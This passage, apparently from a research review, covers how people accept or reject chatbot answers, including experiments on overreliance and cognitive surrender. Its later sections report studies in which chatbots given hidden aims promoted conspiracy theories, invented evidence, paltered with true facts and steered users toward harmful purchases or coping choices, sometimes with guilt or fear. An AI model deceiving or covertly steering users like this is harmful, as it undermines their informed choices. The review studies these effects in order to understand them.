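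Demand effects arise when participants guess what the researchers hope to find and behave accordingly. In drug trials, a placebo hides who received the treatment. The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed said this is often impossible with AI, because people know they are talking to a chatbot. Researchers can still hide group assignments from the people who score the results. A larger sample doesn't remove demand effects, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the real effect and the demand effect combined.

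Researchers also tend to recruit whoever they can reach. The studies discussed in Paskov and colleagues' interviews recruited mainly through partner organisations, social media and targeted outreach, and one study of legal work used law students because lawyers' time was too expensive. Random assignment keeps the comparison between groups in a study fair, but it cannot show that practising lawyers would respond as students do. Experience with AI also matters, since a warning about chatbot errors may not help students who already know about them but may help someone who has never used a chatbot.

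### A thesis that found no change and a study that found a clear drop

For the master's thesis *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, at the University of Maryland, Conway (2025) recruited supporters of Donald Trump who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 US presidential election. Fifteen of them had a three-round conversation with a chatbot meant to weaken this belief. Ten others, the comparison group, talked to a similar chatbot about the best genre of music. The median change in confidence in the belief was zero in both groups. Among the 15, mean confidence was 81.7 out of 100 before and 81.9 after.

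Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, studied 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory in their own words and then talked to GPT-4 Turbo, which either argued against it or, in the control group, discussed an unrelated subject. On a 100-point scale, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study and 12.3 points more in the second. The drop in the first study was still there two months later. For theories about fraud in the 2020 election, the drop was 10.6 points, with a 95% interval from 5.5 to 15.7.

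Conway's small sample of 15 people seems to explain only part of the difference between the two studies. The individual changes in Conway's group had a standard deviation of 14.5 points, mostly because a few people's ratings changed a lot, one of them falling by 40 points. The 95% interval for the average change therefore runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 8. A true fall of 7 points would be compatible with both studies, but a fall of 10.6 lies outside Conway's interval. Because each person gave a rating before and after, the thesis had roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting a fall of that size. These figures are rough, since a few extreme changes carry a lot of weight among 15 people.

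The chatbots were also very different. Costello and colleagues gave theirs each participant's reasons for believing the theory and told it to argue persuasively. Its replies were often hundreds of words long, and a professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims as true. Conway instructed the chatbot to avoid a direct challenge in the first round and to introduce evidence gently in the second. It often departed from these instructions and made generic statements without sources. One participant complained that it "never gave me any facts to review and ponder". This conversation did little for the people in the thesis, but a better-informed one might have done more.

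Conway's participants may also have been harder to persuade. He attributes the result to the strength of political beliefs, which people tie to their morals and their party. Costello and colleagues' data give this some support, since belief fell by only 5.8 points among people who rated their theory as extremely important to their worldview. With 15 people, Conway had only about a 30% chance of detecting a fall of that size. But a weak chatbot would produce the same result, and the thesis has no group that would help tell the two explanations apart.

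The comparison group is also a weak baseline. Its ten members started out 97.7% confident in their taste in music, which left almost no room for an increase, and we can't learn from their answers how belief in election fraud changes without a rebuttal. Costello and colleagues' control group held conspiracy beliefs, as their treatment group did, and rated them twice, so its small changes are a proper baseline.

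A median can also hide a change among a minority of participants. If 40% of participants lower their belief by 25 points and the rest do not change theirs, the mean falls by 10 points but the median change is zero. In the thesis, the mean did not change either, but the median alone would not distinguish the two cases.

Participants in Costello and colleagues' study were Americans who take online surveys for money, and they knew that the AI was arguing against them. Some may therefore have reported lower belief because they thought the researchers wanted it, although a drop that lasts two months is hard to explain this way alone. The study was large, but only about 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme. For them the estimated effect was a rise in belief of 6.5 points, with an interval from a fall of 39 to a rise of 52. Costello and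 colleagues report that this effect differed significantly from the drop for the other theories. That suggests the chatbot's arguments distinguished to some extent between true and false conspiracies, but the group is too small to show how well they protect true beliefs.

### What small studies do well

Lakens, in *Sample Size Justification*, lists limited resources among the reasons researchers give for a sample size. A small sample is acceptable if it suits the question. Conway mainly aimed to find out whether the method was feasible, and 25 people were enough to show that it needed work. The chatbot failed to provide evidence and did not reliably ask its survey questions one at a time. A larger trial with the same chatbot would have measured its effect more precisely but would not have fixed these faults.

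An otherwise strong study by Costello and colleagues had a fault of this kind. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to write petitions against participants' theories, to see who would sign. Many of the petitions did not oppose the theory. For example, someone who believed that the government was hiding aliens got a petition for more government openness about aliens. Other people rated 404 of the petitions, and a majority of raters judged only 199 to oppose the theory. The researchers abandoned the measure. Reading a dozen trial petitions would almost certainly have revealed the problem.

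Finding a fault generally takes far fewer participants than comparing averages. If a problem affects a share p of users, the chance that it shows up at least once among n people is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A study of twelve people therefore has a 93% chance of revealing a problem that affects one user in five. A designer who watches three people close a warning without reading it can change the warning and test it again without knowing exactly how often this happens.

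Paskov and colleagues heard few new themes in their later interviews, and they cite expert studies in which a dozen or fewer interviews were enough to reach that point. Twelve interviews, the number used for the DISARM interface, can reveal reasons and objections that a rating scale misses. For example, one of Conway's participants compared the chatbot's approach to detectives interrogating a suspect, which a score for trust in AI would not have shown. But interviews are poor evidence of how common a reaction is. If none of 12 people mentions a problem, it could still affect up to about 22% of users.

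## Why people accept or reject what an AI system tells them

People usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so they can't compare its answer with the truth. They judge it instead by how well it reads, how sure it sounds, what reasons it gives, whether those reasons are consistent, and who or what seems to be speaking. A cue like this helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it appears more often with the right ones.

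### Epistemic vigilance

In 2010 the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and his colleagues proposed that people have mental mechanisms, called epistemic vigilance, for screening what others tell them. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) explains the theory and applies it to chatbots. On this account, people look for reasons to doubt a statement while they are understanding it, rather than understanding it first and then deciding whether to evaluate it. Those reasons may come from the speaker's competence, goodwill or past record; from hesitation, hedging or misplaced confidence in the delivery; from the situation; or from content that contradicts itself or what the hearer already knows.

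When people screen a claim and find no reason to doubt it, they provisionally accept it. This saves effort, because nobody can investigate everything they hear. But it also lets a source gain acceptance merely by not raising suspicion.

Maynard argues that language models do this without deceiving anyone. He calls their fluency, helpfulness and apparent lack of self-interest "honest non-signals". They are honest because the system really has these characteristics, and non-signals because they don't mean what they would in a person. Someone who talks fluently about kidney disease has probably studied it, but a language model writes just as fluently when its answer is wrong. A person's warmth takes attention and effort, so it is some evidence of goodwill, but a chatbot can be warm to everyone without effort.

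One might object that people already know how to discount cheap talk, since few believe an advertisement that calls a product the best in the world. Maynard replies that people discount advertising because they can see that the claim cost nothing and that the advertiser wants a sale. A chatbot's answer looks like the work of an expert, responds to the user's own question and comes with no visible motive. People also become more critical when they recognise an attempt to persuade them, and asking for help does not feel like being sold something. (The company behind the chatbot may still have something to sell.)

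The argument is a hypothesis, and Maynard himself gives a reason why the problem might fade. People learn much of their vigilance. They grew suspicious of advertising during the twentieth century, and they may grow suspicious of chatbots too. But if a chatbot's wrong answers look just like its right ones, people can learn from experience roughly how often it errs, though not which answers to doubt.

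### Fluency, confident wording and the apparent source

Psychologists have found that people tend to judge a statement as truer when it is easy to process. This is a reasonable rule of thumb with human speakers, for the reason Maynard gives, but with chatbots it makes people more likely to accept right and wrong answers alike.

Confident wording could help people judge which answers to believe, since a chatbot can sound surer of some answers than of others. But by default, chatbots do not add wording that reflects how confident they are, according to UC Irvine's account of experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. The experiments found that people believed firmer wording whether or not it was justified. Confident wording is therefore a good guide to truth only if developers make it match the model's internal confidence, and if that confidence reliably predicts whether its answers are correct.

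The apparent source of a claim can also raise or lower people's trust in it. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) cites earlier research in which people often stopped using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and other research in which people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's on structured tasks. Knowing the source can help people set a sensible overall level of trust, but it doesn't help them identify which answers from a generally reliable system are wrong.

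People also have trouble applying what they know about a source. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes a study in which participants received advice from several kinds of adviser, including one who closely resembled them. The advice improved their performance, but less than it could have, because they took too little account of who was advising them. The researchers think this happens because people give too much weight to their own judgement and struggle to apply a general fact about an adviser to a single decision. Someone may accept that the adviser knows more on average but still decide, a little too often, that the current case is an exception.

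### Explanations and contradictions

Explanations seem more promising, because a reader can follow the reasons and look for a mistake. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 adults in the United States. Each person answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from "Theta", a fictional AI system. The researchers had prepared these replies in advance using real AI systems, and half of the answers were right. Some replies contained only the answer, while others added an explanation, links to sources or both. The table gives the results for replies without sources.

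| | Right answer alone | Right answer with explanation | Wrong answer alone | Wrong answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant agreed with Theta | 67.2% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Confidence in own final answer (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 4.92 | 5.47 |
| Rating of the justification (1 to 7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 2.81 | 5.51 |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up question | 71.4% | 28.2% | 65.3% | 27.6% |

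Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but the difference was not reliable. Participants rated the quality of the explanations almost the same, at an average of 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Persuasive explanations of wrong answers can keep trust high. They also made people less inclined to ask further questions, which removes one way an error might be found.

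When Theta gave no explanation, people agreed with its wrong answers more often than its right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. In a pilot study, fewer than half of the participants had answered each question correctly. The levels of agreement are therefore weak evidence about everyday questions, where a wrong answer may seem less plausible. The study provides better evidence about the effect of adding an explanation, because the researchers randomly assigned which replies had one.

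Kim and colleagues suggest that chatbots explain so much because people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations and developers often tune models on people's ratings of answers. If raters reward detail they cannot check, this training may make answers more convincing without making them more accurate.

Contradictions were a more useful cue. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which is roughly half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. When wrong answers came without any explanation, agreement averaged about 73%. A contradiction therefore seems to have done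 little more than cancel the explanation's persuasive effect.

The researchers did not create these contradictions or assign them at random, so the three questions with contradictions may differ from the other nine in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment didn't test whether people would reject a right answer because its explanation contradicted itself. In this set of replies, every answer with a contradiction in its explanation was wrong, but checking for contradictions would have missed nine of the twelve wrong answers.

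Answers can also contradict each other within a conversation. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people thought aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. One wanted to know whether Tesla launched its first car before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed, checked the individual facts over three more rounds and got the right answer. Others became more confident when ChatGPT repeated the same answer several times, although a system can also repeat a mistake.

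### Cognitive surrender

In Kim and colleagues' main experiment, the AI's answer was always on the screen. Shaw and Nave let people decide whether to consult a chatbot. They say a person shows "cognitive surrender" when they adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny, in place of their own intuition or reasoning. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as they might with a calculator.

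The experiments used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

In the main study, 121 of the 359 participants worked alone. The other 238 had a chatbot based on GPT-4o next to each puzzle, which they could use freely or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others. It gave a short, confident explanation each time.

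People opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. Those who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Both of these last figures include puzzles on which they never opened the chatbot.

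The 79.8% overstates how often the chatbot led people astray. Its wrong answer was the one that many people would have come up with by themselves, and more than half of the answers from people working alone were wrong. A rough estimate of the chatbot's own effect comes from dividing the change in accuracy by the share of puzzles on which people opened it, assuming that it had no effect on the rest:

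Effect of consulting a right chatbot = (71.0 − 45.8) ÷ 0.544 ≈ a gain of 46 points

Effect of consulting a wrong chatbot = (45.8 − 31.5) ÷ 0.528 ≈ a loss of 27 points

Out of every 100 consultations in which the chatbot was wrong, people accepted its answer in about 80, but they missed a puzzle they would otherwise have solved in only about 27. Averaged over both kinds of puzzle, people with the chatbot solved about 51%, five percentage points more than people alone. The chatbot helped on balance, even though it was wrong about half the time, because the puzzles were hard.

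Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers, which is harder to justify. People with access rated their confidence at 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people without it. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not reliably less confident. In a later experiment, which asked about confidence after each puzzle, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot was set to give right or wrong answers.

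Shaw and Nave count a case as surrender when someone consults the chatbot and adopts its wrong answer. This happened in 73.2% of the consultations in which the chatbot was wrong, across all their studies. The measure doesn't show whether people stopped thinking, because someone who thinks about the puzzle, arrives at the tempting answer and sees the chatbot confirm it gets the same score as someone who copies the answer without reading the question. In *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) argue that the theory behind the experiments faces significant challenges as it stands, and they defend a rival framework. The acceptance rates and changes in accuracy do not depend on which theory is right.

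Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about trust in AI used the chatbot more and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them, which counts against Maynard's speculation that sophisticated thinkers may be more vulnerable to AI influence. This evidence is not decisive, though, because these puzzles reward much the same abilities as the intelligence test, and those abilities give no such advantage on a question about an obscure historical date.

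People judged a chatbot's answers much better when they received payment for right answers and feedback. In another experiment, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among people without payment or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.2, compared with about 0.3, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more wary. The experiment always combined payment and feedback, so it can't separate their effects. Outside a laboratory, people seldom get such immediate feedback on a chatbot's answers.

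### When nobody says "I don't know"

In the preprint *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments in which they asked a total of 3,132 people difficult questions and let them decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Access to that advice almost eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgement, whether they had asked for it or the researchers had displayed it unprompted. This happened even when accuracy earned a reward.

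The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Many of the questions were about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, which AI models typically get wrong. If the accuracy figures include questions that people declined to answer, the share of wrong answers rose from 29% to 88%.

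The experiments show that people will give up a correct "I don't know" for a fluent wrong answer. Because all the advice in the experiments was wrong, they do not show that people should say "I don't know" more often when they use a chatbot. When the advice is right 90% of the time, someone who replaces "I don't know" with the chatbot's answer is usually better informed.

### When people trust themselves too much

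In a fact-checking experiment, people made the opposite mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 1,501 people to each judge whether 30 statements, drawn from Wikipedia text and tables, were true. Each statement appeared with an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true and a link to a Google search. The researchers had adjusted the estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements with an estimate of 70% were true, and they explained this to the participants. People earned 35 cents for each correct judgement, with a chance of a larger prize, and learned the right answer after each statement.

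Participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by always following the AI. The totals are close because two differences offset each other. When the AI's estimate was 50%, which gave no guidance, people were right 62% of the time because of their own knowledge and searches. When the estimate was below about 33% or above about 69%, they did worse than they would have by following it, because they overruled good advice too often.

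People might do this because they think too little of the AI or too much of themselves. To separate the two, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how far people's final judgements moved in response to the AI's estimate and in response to what they had found out on their own. One way to express the result uses odds, meaning the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false:

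Final odds = (AI's odds)ᵇ × (own odds)ᶜ

If half of all statements are true and the two sources of information are independent, the best possible judge has b = 1 and c = 1. A value below 1 means a person gives that source too little weight, and a value above 1 means too much. The participants had b = 0.8 and c = 1.6, so they gave slightly too little weight to the AI and far too much to themselves.

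Suppose the AI puts the probability that a statement is true at 80%, and a person's own reading suggests 30%. These probabilities correspond to odds of 4 and 3/7. The best judge multiplies the odds to get about 1.7, which is a probability of 63%, and accepts the statement. A person who uses the participants' weights gets about 44% and rejects it.

In the full analysis, removing people's overconfidence in their own information would have improved accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while removing their neglect of the AI would have improved it by only 0.1. Of the statements participants marked as definitely false, 29% were true, and 16% of those they marked as definitely true were false, which also suggests overconfidence.

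An earlier study of professional radiologists, by some of the same researchers, found a different cause. The radiologists' weights were b = 0.26 and c = 0.87, so they gave their own information about the right weight but largely disregarded the AI. In the example above, they would put the probability at about 41% and also reject the statement. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves but are open to advice. If so, telling people how reliable an AI system is might help the radiologists but would do little for the amateurs, who already gave it nearly the right weight.

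Under-response did only modest harm in this experiment because the AI, a version of GPT-4o without internet access, was not very accurate. Under-response does more harm when the AI is better. Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, on a sample of the same statements with web search, and it classified 86.4% correctly. They predict that people shown its estimates would score only 83.0%. They assume that people would respond to a given probability as participants did in 2024, but people may trust newer systems more.

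### Behavioural signs of overreliance

If overreliance showed in people's behaviour, a designer could detect it without knowing whether each answer was right. Liu and colleagues studied copying and skipped instructions as possible signs. The experiments on cues suggest others, including asking fewer follow-up questions, spending less time and feeling more confident. However, most of these signs accompany justified reliance too.

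Follow-up questions and time spent are imperfect signs of whether people rely too much on an AI. In Kim and colleagues' study, explanations made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, by about the same amount whether the AI's answer was right or wrong. Agarwal and colleagues' participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when it gave a 50% estimate. Spending less time on clearer cases is sensible, and the participants still gave the AI's estimates too little weight. Judging them by time alone would have wrongly suggested that they relied on the AI too much.

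Confidence was not a much better guide to whether people were right. In the think-aloud study, ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 tasks, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine. Their confidence in those nine averaged 6.15 out of 7, compared with 5.97 in the 33 tasks where they agreed with a right answer. These samples are far too small for a firm comparison, but participants did not appear less sure when they were wrong. In Shaw and Nave's larger experiment, confidence in a single answer did somewhat predict whether it was right, as a rating ten points higher was associated with 22% greater odds of a right answer.

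### Which tasks produce which mistake

The experiments differed in many ways at once, so comparing them can suggest causes but can't establish them.

| Experiment | What people saw | How often the AI was right | Pay and feedback | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, main study | A chatbot's answer with a short explanation, if they asked | About half the time | No bonus or feedback | Accepted most wrong answers |
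| Marcoccia and colleagues | AI advice, requested or displayed | Never | Reward for accuracy | Almost stopped saying "I don't know" |
| Kim and colleagues | A prepared answer, with or without an explanation | Half the time | Flat fee, no feedback | Explanations raised acceptance of right and wrong answers |
| Agarwal and colleagues | A probability, with a search link | 73% of the time | Bonus, with feedback on every statement | Gave too little weight to confident estimates |

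Of the possible causes, the form of the AI's output has the best experimental support. Kim and colleagues varied the form at random, and people accepted more answers when an explanation came with them. In the comments, 28 participants said they had gone against Theta, the AI system, when it gave no explanation. A bare probability, like the one in the fact-checking study, gives people even less to persuade them because it comes with no reasons or authoritative-sounding prose. Ordinary chatbots' output is much more like the written answers with explanations, which suggests that their users are more likely to make the mistakes that Shaw and Nave recorded.

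Whether people have evidence of their own probably matters as well. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study reported using an outside source for 64% of the statements, so they often had their own finding to compare with the AI's estimate, and they gave that finding too much weight. Someone who can't remember the colour of a uniform in a film has no evidence of their own to overrate. A person may therefore accept a chatbot's wrong answer about an unfamiliar drug but reject its right answer about a diet they have read two articles on.

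Pay and feedback alone do not explain the contrast. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, pay and feedback made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but Agarwal and colleagues' participants had both and still underused good advice. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants accepted wrong advice even when accuracy earned a reward, so money alone may not be enough to prevent this.

The studies also differ in what participants believed about the system. Agarwal and colleagues explained how reliable the estimates were. Shaw and Nave did not warn participants that the chatbot would be wrong half the time, and participants probably treated it like the chatbots they used at home, which are usually right. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a system that is better than oneself can be the best policy. Accepting 80% of wrong answers served participants badly in the laboratory, but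 the same habit of deferring might be reasonable with a system that rarely errs on such puzzles.

None of these experiments varied both the form of the advice (a probability or a written answer to the same question) and whether people could look things up, so they can't show how much of the contrast comes from the chatbot's prose and how much from what people already know. The cause affects which protections make sense. A warning that made people accept less advice overall would have helped with the film questions, where all the advice was wrong, but in the fact-checking study it would probably have made people overrule good advice even more often.

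## How AI systems manipulate users, and how strongly

Nobody stood to gain from the chatbots' wrong answers about puzzles and films. Other researchers have given chatbots a goal without telling users, then measured how much the chatbots influenced them.

A chatbot can serve a hidden aim by stating falsehoods. It can also present only the true facts that favour one side, as the chatbot promoting the herbal supplement did. It can appeal to fear or guilt so that the user decides before weighing the reasons, or steer its recommendations towards an option that benefits someone else. It can also distort what the user remembers of a document, which undermines any later judgement based on that memory. Most of the experiments combine several of these methods, so it is seldom possible to tell how much each one contributed.

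### False facts and selected facts

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then talked to a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against the theory, typically sending four or five messages. There was no control group that talked about an unrelated subject, because earlier studies with this method had found almost no change in such groups.

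The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the second used the ordinary version. Both versions were allowed to invent evidence. The third experiment also used the ordinary version, but instructed it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| | Rise in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | Fall minus rise | False claims when arguing for |
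|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards (1,092 people) | 13.6 | 12.1 | −1.5 | 26.5% |
| Ordinary version (814 people) | 11.9 | 12.9 | 1.0 | 22.8% |
| Told to be accurate (818 people) | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6.4 | 5.9% |

An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false, so a rise in belief was nearly always a move away from the truth. The fall in belief when the chatbot corrected people, minus the rise when it misled them, therefore measures how well they told truth from falsehood. In the first two experiments this difference was close to zero and well within chance, meaning that people moved about as far when the chatbot misled them as when it corrected them.

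The accuracy instruction opened a gap of 6.4 points by changing how the chatbot behaved, although users were no better at judging arguments. In 14.8% of the conversations where the chatbot was supposed to promote the theory, it did not really try, and often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the chatbot did promote the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the ordinary version's.

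Participants in the third experiment were recruited separately and were on average 11 years younger than those in the second. The researchers also had not registered the third experiment separately in advance. Comparisons between experiments are therefore weaker than comparisons within each one, where the researchers randomly assigned which side the chatbot took.

Even the accurate chatbot raised belief in the theories a little. Costello and colleagues also found that in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims in each experiment, the chatbot still raised belief by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points. They call this paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. For example, a chatbot arguing that the Moon landings were faked could truthfully say that the flag moves in the footage but leave out that an astronaut was twisting the pole.

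The fourth experiment tested four leading models from early 2026 with their normal safeguards, again with permission to invent evidence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, xAI's Grok 4 by 20.9 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory or refused, and belief fell by 14.0 points. These results may date quickly, but they show that a capable model can be built to resist such instructions and that most of those tested did not resist them.

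The share of false claims did not explain how much people's beliefs changed. Claude changed beliefs at least as much as Grok and Gemini did, although 41% of its claims were false, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini.

Participants could not tell from their impressions of the conversation that they were being misled. In the first experiment, they rated arguments for a conspiracy as stronger (4.11 out of 5) than arguments against one (3.84), and their trust in AI rose more after hearing the arguments for it. They had chosen theories they half believed, so the misleading chatbot agreed with them while the honest one contradicted them. Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, whether the chatbot argued for or against the conspiracy, which suggests they were generally more ready to accept what it said.

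### Hidden incentives

A shopping assistant can present itself as neutral while steering customers to whatever earns its owner most, whereas a chatbot that promotes a conspiracy theory is open about its conclusion. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, simulated this hidden steering with 233 people and three assistants based on GPT-4o. The first assistant had instructions to help the user. The second had a hidden aim of moving the user towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same aim and a list of manipulative tactics from the psychological literature.

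Each participant considered three hypothetical situations, about either money or emotional problems. In one money scenario, they chose between four unbranded fitness trackers. One suited the stated needs and budget. The other three were a nonexistent product with few or no reviews, an over-featured one that exceeded the budget, and one with a subscription that eventually cost more. In the emotional scenarios, the best option was to deal with the problem actively, and the harmful ones were to withdraw, vent without reflection or blame oneself. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

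| | Neutral assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Money: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures in the table, but its reported effect sizes match the ones used here.)

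Moves to a harmful option include switches from one harmful option to another, which helps explain why the neutral assistant's figures are not zero. Comparison with the neutral assistant is a good test of the hidden aim's effect, because all the participants talked with an assistant and only its instructions differed.

Each group had only about 40 people, who made three choices each. If each person's choices were correlated at 0.5, the roughly 115 decisions per group would carry about as much information as 58 independent ones. The 33-point difference in the money scenarios would still be nearly four standard errors from zero, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

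Most people did not seem to notice the assistant's hidden aim. In the money scenarios, 86.8% of those with the plain hidden-aim assistant described it as helpful, and 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. In the emotional scenarios, 8.1% mentioned such signs. The researchers did not ask about motives directly, so more people may have had doubts they did not mention.

### Changes in belief and changes in behaviour

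Rating a preference on a ten-point scale has no financial consequences for participants. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) added choices that participants believed would affect their pay. The Google DeepMind study tested Google's own Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

Participants considered a public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two food supplements. About a third of them read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to the model, whose covert goal was to promote one side. For half of these participants, the model also had instructions to use manipulative tactics. For the rest, it had instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

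Afterwards, people could give up part of a bonus to donate to a campaign group or try a supplement, or stake an extra bonus on their chosen investments. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictional, as participants learned at the end. The percentages below come from the paper's counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who started on the opposite side from the cards or the model.

| | One-sided cards | AI with a covert goal | AI with a covert goal and tactics |
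|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Conversations with the model affected beliefs much more than spending. In policy and finance, they changed many more minds than the cards did, but the difference in spending was clearly beyond chance only in finance. Even in finance, people staked the bonus on their own final allocation, whichever fund it favoured, so some of the increase may reflect confidence gained from talking the decision through.

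The comparison group read cards that were also one-sided, so the table shows how much more a conversation influenced people than slanted cards did. That difference is smaller than the total effect of the slant. The study also had no group with a neutral chatbot. As Akbulut and colleagues note, people may have changed their investments partly because a conversation explained the funds better than cards could.

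Participants in India were more likely than those in the UK and the US to act on health and policy questions, although their existing views strengthened less often. These figures combine the AI groups with the card group, so they may reflect people's general willingness to sign or donate more than their susceptibility to AI.

Costello and colleagues found a similar split in their fourth experiment. People wrote a social media post about their theory before and after talking to a chatbot, and said how likely they were to share it. When the chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people ready to publish a post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. When it argued for the theory, that share rose by about nine points with Claude and Grok and by four with Gemini. None of these increases was clearly more than chance, even though all three models had substantially raised people's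 private belief in the theory.

People are probably more careful in public because sharing a falsehood can damage their reputation. This care might slow the spread of a false belief, but it would not protect someone who acts on it in private, for example by ordering sodium bromide.

### Emotional pressure and other tactics

Akbulut and colleagues used a separate language model to label replies in the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, such as guilt, fear and false urgency. The tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for them and in 8.8% when they did not. People changed sides at similar rates in the two groups, 49% in one and 46% in the other, and chance could easily explain the difference.

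In the health conversations, the instruction to use tactics did seem to matter, since 55% changed sides with it and 41% without it. But people found the health chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable, particularly when it had no tactics to use. The labelling covered only the policy conversations, so the labels can't show which tactics, if any, made the difference.

People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it cast another group in a bad light or raised doubts about other sources of information. None of the tactics was significantly associated with what people did afterwards.

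These are correlations within conversations, and the causation could be reversed. A model might use guilt because the user is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective. The labels are also uncertain, since the labelling model was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones.

In Sabour and colleagues' study, giving the assistant a list of tactics made no measurable difference to people's choices. But the groups were too small to rule out a sizeable effect. In the money scenarios, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 20 points fewer harmful choices to about 16 more. The assistant without the list still had the user's personality scores and instructions to consider that person's vulnerabilities before replying, so the study compares tactics the model came up with to tactics the researchers supplied.

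When the assistant had the list, its replies were mostly pleasant, and someone watching for pressure would have found little of it. In the emotional scenarios, 45.8% of its replies were meant to make the user feel good, and 5.1% were meant to induce guilt.

### Altered memory of what was read

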